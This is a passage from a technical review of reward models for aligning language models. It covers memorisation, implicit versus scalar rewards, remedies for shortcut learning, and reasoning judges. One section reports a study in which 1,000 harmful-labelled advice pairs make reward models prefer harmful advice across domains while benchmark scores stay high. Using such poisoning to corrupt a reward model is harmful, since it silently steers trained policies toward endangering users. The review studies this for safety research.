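These reward models were built on a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers used LoRA, which usually reduces memorisation, and trained only a set of added parameters about 2% the size of the original model. But they trained for three passes through the data, and held-out accuracy peaked after the first, then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A model trained for a single pass would probably have memorised less. The individual estimates are also noisy because there were only five held-out runs per pair.

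The researchers repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, training on each pair in eight runs and holding it out in two. All three measures correlated strongly with those of the smaller model, and the features came out in nearly the same order of importance. The larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs. The results are therefore less likely to be a quirk of one small model, but the researchers don't claim that they hold beyond 10 billion parameters. The preference for length isn't universal, since several newer Skywork models penalise long answers. Which preference a model applies too broadly presumably depends on which answers were preferred in its training pairs.

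### A scalar head and a language model's own probabilities

How far a preference carries over also depends on how the model produces its score. A policy trained with DPO can act as a reward model without a scalar head. Its implicit reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the probability that the trained policy gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability that the policy gave before training, and β is a constant. An answer that training has made twice as probable gets a reward of 0.69β. An explicit reward model uses a scalar head instead. Both kinds can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss, yet they generalise differently.

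*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* explains the difference in a simplified setting, where answers are one token long and the network's vectors stay fixed during training. Suppose "Yes" beats "No" in the training data, and the test pair is "Sure" and "Nope". Let the vector for "Yes" be (1, 1) and the vector for "No" be (−1, 1). Training moves the scalar head's weights along the difference, (2, 0), perhaps to (1, 0). If "Sure" is (0.8, 0.6) and "Nope" is (−0.7, 0.9), their scores are 0.8 and −0.7. The reward model ranks them correctly, although neither word was in the training data, because words with similar meanings have similar vectors.

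The implicit reward model cannot generalise this way. A language model gives every token a separate row of weights, and training on this pair raises the row for "Yes" and lowers the row for "No". Suppose "Yes" and "No" start with probabilities of 0.3 each, "Sure" and "Nope" with 0.1 each, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.2. Suppose also that training triples the relative weight of "Yes" and cuts that of "No" to a third. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, "Yes" has 0.64 and "No" has 0.07. "Sure" and "Nope" have both fallen from 0.1 to 0.07, so their implicit rewards are equal, and more training would keep them equal. The paper proves that accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50% under these assumptions, counting a tie as half right.

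With longer answers, the result can be worse than a tie, because raising a chosen answer's reward can lower the reward of its paraphrase. The effect of a training step on a new answer depends on how each of its tokens pairs with each token of the chosen answer. Matching tokens raise the new answer's reward if their contexts are similar. Different tokens that could have filled the same place can lower it, since making one wording more probable makes another less probable.

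One test of this used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. In the training data, four answers that agree were always chosen over four that disagree. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these pairs perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far below chance. The implicit models had learned which words to reward, and the paraphrases used different words.

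The contrast is weaker with ordinary data. The researchers trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, using six language models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Test pairs | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| The same with reworded answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
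| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

The scalar head scored higher on the reworded answers, but its score had fallen by 8.7 points, compared with 4.4 for the implicit reward. Most of its advantage was already present on the ordinary held-out pairs. The paper attributes this to held-out answers being new wordings of familiar kinds of content, which is reasonable but makes the experiment a less direct test of rewording. Training on mathematics gave a clearer result. Both models scored about 97% on held-out pairs, but on a second set of mathematics answers, written differently, the implicit reward dropped to 51.5% while the scalar head stayed above 90%.

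When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit reward was almost 10 points more accurate than the scalar head. The paper doesn't establish why. Its theory concerns changes in wording and gives no reason to expect either kind of model to do better when the subject changes. The main conclusions also held for a generative reward model that judges an answer's quality with "Yes" or "No", which behaved like the scalar head.

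A model can judge answers well even when it can't generate them. This counts against the idea that implicit rewards are weak because a policy has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The researchers tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model never produced a valid route, but it separated valid from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly ahead of the explicit model's 98.0%.

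Lin and colleagues had measured the gap earlier, in 35 experiments with three language models. The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of comparisons on held-out data and in more than 90% on data from other sources. Out of distribution, the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most. Their test sets came mainly from chat, web questions and summarisation, which may be why they didn't see the reversal that appeared on mathematics and code.

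The gap also affected policies trained on the reward models' labels. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward model to label new answers, then trained a 2-billion-parameter policy on those labels with DPO. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 started at 10.1%. After two rounds, it was 13.9% with labels from the explicit model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit one.

### A thousand harmful pairs

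A reward model that applies its preferences to new wording will apply bad preferences too. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) looked for emergent misalignment in two leading reward models, the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen versions of Skywork-Reward-V2. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful material changes a model's behaviour well outside that material. Other researchers had found it in language models, for example after training on insecure code.

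Puri and Prakash had a language model write questions asking for medical advice, each with a sound answer and a harmful one. In one example, a two-year-old has had her first seizure during a fever. The sound answer tells the parents to have her seen by a doctor the same day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to hospital. Puri and Prakash labelled the harmful answer as chosen in all 1,000 pairs. They did the same with 1,000 pairs of financial advice. As a control, they used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the chosen one was more polite.

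A different language model wrote the test pairs, so that a reward model couldn't succeed by recognising the first language model's style. One test covered advice in eight domains, including medicine and finance. The other used eight open-ended questions on general topics, with 100 pairs for each. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the Llama-based reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

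| Test | Original | Politeness control | Medical harm | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice in eight domains | 0.0 | 9.5 | 87.6 | 97.6 |
| General questions | 0.5 | 0.1 | 16.9 | 36.9 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 95.5% for the financial model on advice, but the difference doesn't change the result. Training on medical pairs alone made the model prefer harmful answers about home repairs in every test pair and harmful legal advice in 97% of pairs.

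The effect on general questions varied widely by topic. The financial model preferred the harmful answer in 90% of pairs about a husband and 68% of pairs about making a quick buck, but in only 3% of pairs about historical figures. The questions with large shifts look like requests for advice. The model seems to have learned a preference broader than finance but narrower than harm in general, perhaps for confident, risky recommendations. Accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2 also suggests a limited shift. It fell from 96.3% to 89.8% after the financial training and to 85.3% after the medical training, but a general preference for harm would have lowered it much further.

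A developer choosing a reward model by its benchmark score could easily miss the change. The overall RewardBench 2 score fell from 83.8 to 79.0 with financial pairs and 78.5 with medical pairs. Both altered models still scored higher than the unaltered Qwen version, which scored 77.9.

The score gaps help to explain how so few pairs could undo the reward models' original training on 26 million pairs. The original Llama-based model scored sound advice 37 points above harmful advice on average, a very large gap for a Bradley-Terry model. The politeness control cut this lead to 3.0 points, and harmful training turned it into a deficit of 2.6 or 3.6 points. The weights of the scalar head barely changed in any of these runs, but the vectors of sound and harmful answers went from 27.6° apart in the original model to about 4° apart after either kind of training.

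So narrow fine-tuning first pushed the vectors together regardless of what it taught, and the content of the pairs then determined which side ended up slightly ahead. The timing supports this account. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the lead had already shrunk to 8 or 9 points, but the models preferred the harmful answer in only 8% of pairs with medical training and 3% with financial training. Puri and Prakash haven't shown that the reversal requires this shrinkage. Testing that would require fine-tuning a model while keeping its original gaps fixed.

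The control may have scored 9.5% on advice pairs because it learned to favour reassurance, a shortcut of the usual kind. Its polite answers tended to be vaguer and more comforting than the alternatives, and the harmful answers in the test were often the comforting ones.

Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same pairs with DPO. Measured by average log-probability per token, the Llama model's preference for harmful advice rose from 24.8% to 66.8% with medical pairs and 71.2% with financial pairs. The Qwen model's rose only from 22.5% to about 30%. Both reward models' preference for harmful advice exceeded 87%. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the direction of the difference fits the theory that the scalar head transfers whatever preference it is given to answers in new words.

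Most of these results come from a single run, and both reward models come from the same developer. The researchers didn't train a policy on the altered rewards, so the damage to a policy is an inference.

### Restraining the spread of scores

One repair targets the size of the scores. Lengthening the vector h enlarges the score even if the vector's direction stays the same. Once a model ranks a training pair correctly, longer vectors widen the gap between the two scores and lower the loss, even if the model has learned nothing new about the answers. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) identify excessive variation in the length of these vectors as the main source of overfitting in Bradley-Terry models.

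Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BT-BSR), adds a penalty when the scores in a training batch don't add up to zero. This doesn't conflict with the rankings, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. Scores of 2, −1, 1 and −2 incur no penalty. If the first score rises to 12, the sum becomes 10, and the penalty pushes it back towards zero. Scores of 12 and −12 would cancel, however, so the method restrains extreme scores only indirectly, by making it hard for a single answer to score far above or below the rest of its batch.

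Hong and colleagues tested BT-BSR in four situations, combining familiar or new prompts with answers from familiar or new language models. They used a fixed reward model as the standard instead of human judgement. BT-BSR did better than plain Bradley-Terry training in all four, including the in-distribution case, where both the prompts and the models were familiar. It raised accuracy on the complex tasks in RM-Bench by more than 5% when applied to high-quality data and an 8-billion-parameter model. A policy trained with the resulting rewards wrote answers that were 40% shorter and won 7% more often on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbot answers.

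Shorter answers with a higher win rate suggest that the regularised model rewarded length alone less. But the penalty only limits how large a score can become, and a small score can still depend on authorship or comforting language. Verhoeven and colleagues, like Puri and Prakash, used a related penalty that centres scores around zero, and both groups still observed their effects. Because the two penalties aren't identical, this only suggests that limiting scores leaves shortcuts in place.

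### Rating several qualities of one answer

When accurate answers also tend to be longer, training on preference labels alone teaches a reward model to reward both accuracy and length. Rating each quality separately would distinguish them. For example, a short, accurate answer could score 5 for accuracy and 1 for detail, while a padded, wrong answer could score 1 and 4. A model that has to reproduce all four scores can't represent accuracy and length as the same thing.

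*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* combines the two kinds of training. One network turns each answer into a vector, which two heads take as input. The Bradley-Terry head learns from preference pairs, and the other learns to predict ratings of individual attributes. Both losses adjust the shared network, so the ratings also affect the vector that the preference head reads.

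The paper argues that each task makes up for a weakness in the other. Good attribute ratings are scarce, so a model trained on them alone tends to score answers poorly. Adding preference pairs, which are far more plentiful, improves its vectors. The ratings also make the preference score harder for a policy to exploit on unfamiliar data. According to the paper, most defences against such exploitation have been tested in-distribution, and leading methods struggle when test data differ from training data. With joint training, a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

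The comparison with the larger model shows that the extra supervision helps considerably, but it doesn't isolate the gain in generalisation. Isolating it would require training two models of the same size, one on pairs alone and one on pairs and attribute ratings, and reporting the change in accuracy separately for familiar and unfamiliar data. The approach also depends on the ratings. If raters confused detail with accuracy, the attribute head would learn the same confusion, and the ratings can't correct the model's errors about qualities missing from the rating form.

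### Separating the prompt from the answer

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, start from the observation that a reward model can widen the gap between two answers without learning anything about how they relate to the prompt. They divide the gap into two parts:

score gap = prompt-free gap + prompt-related gap

The prompt-free gap is the difference between the rewards a model would give two answers without the prompt. The prompt-related gap is whatever the prompt adds. Suppose that, without the prompt, a model scores "Dolphin and shark." 0.5 below a fuller list of ocean animals. With a prompt that asks for two species, it scores the short answer 0.8 above the longer one, so the prompt-related gap is 1.3. In another pair, the total gap might be 2.0, of which 1.9 is prompt-free. The model ranks that pair correctly and with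 more confidence, but its preference would be almost the same for any question.

In ordinary Bradley-Terry training, an increase in either part lowers the loss. Mao and colleagues calculate the prompt-free gap during training and prioritise pairs where it is small. The ocean-animals pair would come early and the pair with a gap of 1.9 later.

They built two datasets to test the method. In one, the chosen answer is longer in 80% of the pairs and shorter in 20%. Priorities can help because if each pair with a longer chosen answer counted a quarter as much as the others, the two groups would carry equal weight and length would no longer predict the label. Once a model has begun to favour long answers, its prompt-free gap will be large on the 80% and negative on the 20%, so the method prioritises the exceptions without measuring length. These exceptions are the kind of pairs that Verhoeven and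 colleagues' models could only memorise.

The other dataset contains adversarial prompts, where changing the question can reverse which of two answers is better. A model that ignores the question can't rank the answers correctly in both cases. Mao and colleagues report that their method learns preferences that generalise better and removes existing biases. However, the researchers added the bias in the 80% dataset themselves, and the method should do well when the unwanted cue is unrelated to the prompt. Sycophancy would be harder to detect this way, because the model has to read the user's opinion in the prompt before it can favour an answer that agrees.

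Some prompt-free preferences are also worth keeping. A coherent paragraph is better than a garbled one in reply to almost any question, and a dangerous instruction is usually worse than a safe one. Giving such pairs low priority might make a model slower to learn basic quality, so the method probably works better for a model that has already learned those basics than for one starting from scratch.

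### Editing the chosen answer during training

*DynaCF* also changes how much each pair counts, but it finds suspicious pairs by testing them. Before training, simple rules produce edited versions of each chosen answer that change its formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases but are meant to preserve its content. For mathematics and code, a check confirms that elements such as numbers remain. During training, the current reward model compares each edited version with the original rejected answer. A large change in the margin suggests that the model's preference depended on surface features of the chosen answer.

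The sensitivity s of a pair is the average change in its margin, plus an extra amount for each edit that reverses the verdict. The weight of the pair in the Bradley-Terry loss is then

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Suppose a pair has a margin of 1.2, and its two edited versions have margins of 1.0 and 0.8. The changes are 0.2 and 0.4, so their average, s, is 0.3 and the pair keeps a weight of 0.7. If the edited margins are instead 0.7 and −0.1, the changes average 0.9 and the model's preference reverses in one version, so the pair gets the minimum weight of 0.1. The model never trains on the edited answers. Unlike the paraphrase penalty described earlier, this method only reduces the influence of pairs on which the model seems to be using a shortcut.

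The researchers trained models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. The table compares them with plain Bradley-Terry models on three benchmarks from other sources. In RM-Bench's Easy pairs, the correct answer has the more attractive style, while in its Hard pairs the incorrect answer does.

| Test | 4B, plain | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, plain | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
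| RM-Bench Easy | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 74.4 | 78.2 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RewardBench | 83.2 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

The method improves accuracy most on Hard pairs, where shortcuts do the most harm, and hardly changes it on Easy pairs. Easy pairs resemble the training distribution in that their cues point to the right answer. So the method, unlike the paraphrase penalty, seems to lose little accuracy when shortcuts work.

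Style still had a strong influence after the repair. The gap between Easy and Hard pairs fell from 50.0 points to 41.1 for the smaller model and from 40.5 to 36.0 for the larger one. The smaller model's 50.0% on Hard pairs is no better than guessing. The repair also helped the larger model less, adding only 0.1 points on RewardBench 2.

The results depended heavily on when the sensitivities were measured. Measuring them once before training and keeping the weights fixed lowered the smaller model's overall RM-Bench score from 69.0 to 66.4, below plain Bradley-Terry training. Measuring them once after a short warm-up gave 67.7. Regular updates gave scores between 70.6 and 72.6, with more frequent updates doing better, and continuous updates gave 73.1. An untrained scalar head hasn't learned stable preferences, so the change in its score after an edit is mostly noise. The right pairs to hold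 back also change as the model learns, and filtering the dataset in advance can't account for this.

Some of the gain may instead come from making the model less confident about pairs with large margins, as BT-BSR does. The sensitivity is measured in the same units as the scores, which spread out during Bradley-Terry training, so these pairs will tend to show large changes after an edit. Dividing each change by the current spread of the scores would test this explanation. The edits also cover only the chosen answer, so they miss cues in the rejected answer, and the rules can remove only surface features that someone thought to write a rule for. Heavier formatting is easy to strip out, but traces of a particular language model's style, which were the strongest correlate of memorisation in PRISM, would probably survive most of these edits.

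## Do chain-of-thought reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones?

The fixes to Bradley-Terry training described so far all keep the scalar head. Reasoning before the verdict might help more on unfamiliar cases, where learned associations are least reliable. The claim that it does comes largely from Mahan and colleagues, who report in their abstract that their trained generative judges matched Bradley-Terry models on familiar data and beat them by 10% to 45% on unfamiliar data. Their detailed results support a narrower claim, because the winning judge differed from the Bradley-Terry model in several ways.

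### The original experiment

All the models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One group trained on 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and another on UltraInteract's mathematics, code and logic pairs. The researchers tested each group on held-out pairs from its own source and on RewardBench. They compared a Bradley-Terry model, PairRM (which reads both answers together and outputs a comparison score), a generative model that outputs only the letter of the better answer, and several judges that reason before choosing. Each generative score in the main results is a majority vote over 32 samples.

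After training on UltraFeedback, the main designs performed about equally well in distribution. The three without reasoning scored 73% to 74%, and STaR-DPO, the best reasoning judge, scored 73.9%. On RewardBench, STaR-DPO scored 81.9%, the letter-only model scored 78.9%, and the Bradley-Terry model and PairRM scored lower.

Most of that three-point lead came from the safety section, where STaR-DPO scored 91.0% and the best model without reasoning scored 81.8%. If RewardBench's four sections count equally, this gap accounts for at least 2.3 of the three points. On the other sections, the letter-only model did about as well as STaR-DPO. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had presumably learned to handle dangerous requests before this experiment, and writing out its reasoning may let the judge use that knowledge even though its new training data are mostly about something else.

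The models trained on UltraInteract differed much more. In distribution, the scalar models scored highest, at about 94%, compared with 90.2% for STaR-DPO. On RewardBench's reasoning items, the Bradley-Terry model did worse than guessing, the letter-only model scored 70.8%, and STaR-DPO scored 87.2%. An untrained Llama judge that reasoned first scored 76.6% on these items, beating the UltraInteract-trained models that did not reason first.

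A model that scores below chance must be following a cue that favours wrong answers. That cue may be authorship, because in RewardBench's mathematics items humans wrote the correct solutions and machines wrote the incorrect ones. A scalar model that had learned what good machine-written steps look like might therefore prefer the incorrect solution. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, part of STaR-DPO's large lead comes from how RewardBench was built.

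On the sections that don't test reasoning, the untrained judge scored highest, at 78.0%, and STaR-DPO scored 75.0%. Training the reasoning judge on mathematics, code and logic therefore made it slightly less accurate elsewhere, though the models that don't write a reasoning trace did worse.

### Three ways to train a trace

STaR stands for Self-Taught Reasoner, a method in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning. Mahan and colleagues divided each dataset into three parts and trained in three rounds. In each round, the current model wrote one trace and verdict for every pair in one part, then trained on the results.

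STaR-SFT is the variant that trains only on traces with correct verdicts. STaR-DPO pairs such a trace, t⁺, with a trace t⁻ that reached the wrong verdict, and minimises

L = −ln σ(β[ln(π(t⁺) / π_ref(t⁺)) − ln(π(t⁻) / π_ref(t⁻))])

where each t includes its verdict and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the formula for the implicit reward. The researchers set β to 1. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with traces as the competitors instead of answers.

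For the third variant, the rationaliser, a language model is given the correct verdict and explains why the preferred answer is better. The judge then trains on this explanation followed by the verdict, using a prompt that omits the verdict. The table shows accuracy in per cent after the first and third rounds, with 32 votes.

| Training data and method | Held-out pairs, round 1 | Held-out pairs, round 3 | RewardBench, round 1 | RewardBench, round 3 |
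|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, STaR-SFT | 68.6 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 77.1 |
| UltraFeedback, STaR-DPO | 71.3 | 73.6 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| UltraFeedback, rationaliser | 73.1 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 69.5 |
| UltraInteract, STaR-SFT | 75.0 | 80.1 | 74.2 | 72.0 |
| UltraInteract, STaR-DPO | 86.5 | 90.2 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| UltraInteract, rationaliser | 85.1 | 90.8 | 68.6 | 58.2 |

On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, STaR-SFT scored about the same as the untrained judge (67.8%). This makes sense because the method mostly trains the model to repeat what it would have written anyway. Training the model by contrasting good traces with bad ones helped much more.

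The rationaliser matched STaR-DPO on held-out pairs from both datasets but fell far behind it on RewardBench, and the gap grew with each round. On UltraInteract, its held-out accuracy rose by nearly 6 points while its RewardBench accuracy fell by more than 10. A judge that writes out its reasoning can therefore still overfit its training distribution, as a scalar model does.

Mahan and colleagues suggest that the explanations were unlike anything the judge would have written itself. The judge could imitate them on familiar pairs, but on new ones it reasoned in a different way from the explanations it had trained on. Another possible cause is the rationaliser's learning rate, which was twenty times that of the STaR judges. A high rate makes a model more likely to lose abilities it already had.

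A further experiment gives mixed support to the first explanation. The researchers ran STaR-SFT on UltraFeedback, using traces from other language models in the first round and the judge's own traces in later rounds. With GPT-4's traces, the judge initially scored 69.6% on RewardBench and recovered to 78.3% by the third round, as the explanation predicts. With traces from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it fell from 77.1% to 63.4%, even though the later rounds used its own traces. The source of the traces clearly matters, but it can't fully explain the results. Later judges such as RM-R1 and Think-RM are trained with RL to generate their traces.

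### Text, trace or vote?

STaR-DPO differs from a Bradley-Terry model in at least three ways. It takes both answers as input and gives its verdict as text, it generates reasoning before the verdict, and in the headline results it takes a vote over 32 samples. The letter-only model controls for the first difference, and the single-sample results separate the effect of reasoning from that of voting. The table shows RewardBench accuracy after training on UltraFeedback.

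| Judge | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Letter only | 78.9 |
| STaR-DPO, round 2, one trace | 78.5 |
| STaR-DPO, round 2, 32 votes | 81.9 |
| STaR-DPO, round 3, one trace | 79.2 |
| STaR-DPO, round 3, 32 votes | 82.6 |

The reasoning judge outperformed the model that wrote a single letter only with voting across multiple traces. With one trace, it was no better. In distribution, a single trace scored about 72%, slightly worse than the models without reasoning.

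The comparison slightly disadvantages reasoning. The researchers sampled traces at a temperature of 1, so a single trace can go wrong by chance. A vote over letter-only verdicts picks the more probable letter, which removes that kind of chance from the control. Part of the gain from the 32 votes therefore comes from recovering accuracy lost to random sampling. A single trace made from the most probable tokens would be a fairer comparison, and it might score somewhere between the two figures. Still, a developer who samples only one trace per verdict shouldn't expect the 81.9%.

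After training on UltraInteract, the reasoning trace itself probably did help. STaR-DPO beat the letter-only model by 16.4 points on the reasoning items. Voting added 4.9 points on RewardBench as a whole, and if it added about as much on these items, it leaves more than 11 points of the lead unexplained. Replacing the scalar head with a letter answer made an even larger difference, raising accuracy from below 50% to 70.8% without any reasoning.

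Even this control doesn't separate the effect of giving a verdict in text from that of comparing two answers directly, because the letter-only model does both. PairRM also reads both answers together, yet it did worse than the letter-only model on RewardBench, which suggests that the pairwise format isn't enough. In the earlier comparison of explicit and implicit rewards, a generative model judging one answer at a time behaved much like a scalar head. Perhaps the benefit requires both features. An experiment could test this by training models with all four combinations of scalar or text output and one or two answers as input.

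### The same trade-off without any reasoning

*GRAM*, by Wang and colleagues, confirms that a generative reward model can generalise better than a scalar one without writing any reasoning. They trained a scalar model and a letter-only generative model from the same base, on the same 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. They tested both on 1,000 held-out pairs, on RewardBench, and on HHH-Alignment, a small benchmark of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They also trained a scalar model with an extra next-token loss, so that it kept learning to generate text as it learned to score.

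| Base model and design | Held-out pairs | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| 8B, scalar with text loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| 8B, letter only | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| 3B, scalar | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| 3B, scalar with text loss | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| 3B, letter only | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

The plain scalar model won in distribution at both sizes, by 2.5 and 3.0 points, but lost on RewardBench by about 6. The in-distribution result is less certain because, with 1,000 held-out pairs, each score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points. The letter-only 8B model led on all four sections of RewardBench, with the largest gain on ordinary chat. In Mahan and colleagues' UltraFeedback results, by contrast, the reasoning judge's extra gain came mostly from safety.

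Wang and colleagues suggest that the pairwise ranking loss gives such a strong signal that a capable language model overfits it. The generative model has the harder task of handling an instruction and two answers in one string, which may push it towards more general rules. But the loss can't be the main difference, because the two losses have nearly the same mathematical form. Another plausible reason is that a new scalar head's output has no meaning before training, whereas a language model has already learned what it means to name the better of two answers.

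The extra text loss should show whether keeping the model's language ability is what matters, but its results are inconsistent. At 8 billion parameters, it closed more than half of the gap on RewardBench and gave the best in-distribution score of the three, but at 3 billion it made the scalar model worse on every test.

GRAM adds a first stage without preference labels, in which the model learns to write two different answers to each prompt. It then learns to choose between them. The 8B version scored 70.4% on held-out pairs and 85.1% on RewardBench, and the 3B version scored 70.6% and 83.6%. Both beat the plain scalar model on every test, so generative reward models don't have to lose in-distribution accuracy.

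One experiment tested this first stage on summarisation, training every model on 5,000 labelled pairs. Accuracy was 56.5% without the first stage, 67.4% with a first stage on general answers that excluded summaries, 71.6% when those answers included summaries, and 74.7% when the first stage used only summaries. Including summaries in the first stage therefore raised accuracy by up to 7.3 points without additional labels. So some of the accuracy a reward model loses on unfamiliar data is lost because the text is unfamiliar, and can be recovered without more labels.

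The scalar models' weakness also appeared in best-of-N selection. Wang and colleagues scored the selected answers with two further reward models. One was trained on Unified-Feedback, like the models under test, and the other on preference data that match the test prompts. The scalar models' choices scored well with the first but poorly with the second. For the baselines, the second score began to fall once the number of candidates passed about 54, while GRAM largely avoided this decline. Because both scorers are reward models, the result shows how far models agree with each other and is only indirect evidence of what people would prefer.

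### Shared data, different starting points

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report the largest experiment with both designs. Their dataset has more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators, including specialists in science and programming and speakers of 13 languages other than English. They trained scalar models and reasoning judges on the same subsets of this data, then tested them on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, where a model must pick the correct answer from two options for questions about knowledge, logic, mathematics and code.

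They trained the reasoning judges with GRPO, an RL method that compares several sampled outputs for the same prompt. Each judge writes an analysis, a helpfulness score for each answer and a ranking from 1 to 6. The reward subtracts the difference between each of these numbers and the annotators' number, and a further 100 if the judge breaks the output format. For example, if the annotators gave helpfulness scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2, a judge that gives scores of 5 and 2 and a ranking of 1 gets a reward of −2. The table gives the accuracy of both designs in per cent.

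| Training pairs | RM-Bench: scalar | One trace | 32 traces | JudgeBench: scalar | One trace | 32 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3 | 78.5 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| English subsets | 79.9 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 77.1 |
| Multilingual subset | 82.4 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 69.4 | 72.3 | 76.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.3 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 75.7 |

Here a single reasoning trace beat the scalar model in seven of eight comparisons, and averaging scores over 32 traces raised accuracy further. On RM-Bench, with all the HelpSteer3 data, reasoning raised accuracy from 82.7% to 91.4% on mathematics and from 66.1% to 75.0% on code. It made almost no difference on chat (73.6% and 73.7%) and slightly lowered accuracy on safety, from 91.4% to 90.6%.

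Reasoning did not reduce reliance on style. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer, the scalar model scored 71.9% and the reasoning judge 71.2%. The choice of training pairs mattered far more. A scalar model trained only on the multilingual subset scored 80.0% on the same pairs, while a reasoning judge trained on that subset scored 75.1%. When the wrong answer became more verbose, the English scalar model's preference for a concise right answer fell from 84.6% to 59.8% of pairs, while the multilingual scalar model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Changing the training data therefore looks like a more promising way to reduce length bias than adding a reasoning trace.

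The main comparison has a serious flaw because the two designs started from different language models. The scalar models used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The reasoning judges used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a smaller model that NVIDIA derived from the 70B model and trained further on reasoning tasks. The researchers switched after the reasoning judge failed to train well from the 70B model, a failure they report in full. The next table shows the results for all the HelpSteer3 data, with one reasoning trace per verdict.

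| Starting model | Design | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Scalar | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Reasoning judge | 72.5 | 53.4 |
| Nemotron-Super-49B | Reasoning judge | 82.7 | 75.1 |

When both designs started from the same model, the scalar reward model scored 6.0 points higher than the reasoning judge on one benchmark and 15.5 points higher on the other. The reasoning judge scored close to chance on JudgeBench. Changing only its starting model raised its scores by 10.2 and 21.7 points, more than the gap between the two designs in the main comparison. The reasoning trace evidently helps a model that can already reason well, and in this case that skill came from training unrelated to preferences.

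That table lacks a scalar model built on Nemotron-Super-49B. If such a model scored close to 82.7 on RM-Bench, the improvement would be due to the reasoning-trained base, whereas a score near 78.5 would mean it was due to the reasoning trace. A reasoning judge built on the original Llama might also do better than the failed run suggests, since the researchers had less reason to tune it once they had found a better base.

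The models also differed in supervision and computation. The reasoning judges learned from individual helpfulness scores, which the scalar models didn't use. Training on all the HelpSteer3 data took 3,264 node-hours (each an hour on eight H100 processors) for the reasoning judge and 30 for the scalar model. The experiment includes no comparable scores on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, so we can't tell from it whether the advantage grows with distance from the training data.

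### Critics that estimate the value of an unfinished solution

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest measurement so far of how the gap changes under distribution shift. It studies a related kind of judge called a value model, or critic, which reads an unfinished solution and predicts the reward that a particular policy will earn by completing it. RL can use these predictions to work out which steps helped. This task differs from judging human preferences because the correct prediction depends on how capable the policy is.

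The team compared scalar critics with critics that reason first and then write a whole number from 0 to 10. Both kinds started from Qwen3 base models and learned to predict Qwen3-8B-Base's success on mathematics problems. To measure the true value of an unfinished solution, the team had that model complete it several times and averaged the results. The table shows each critic's mean squared error (lower is better) on the original problem set and three others.

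| Test problems | Scalar critic | Reasoning critic | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (training source) | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

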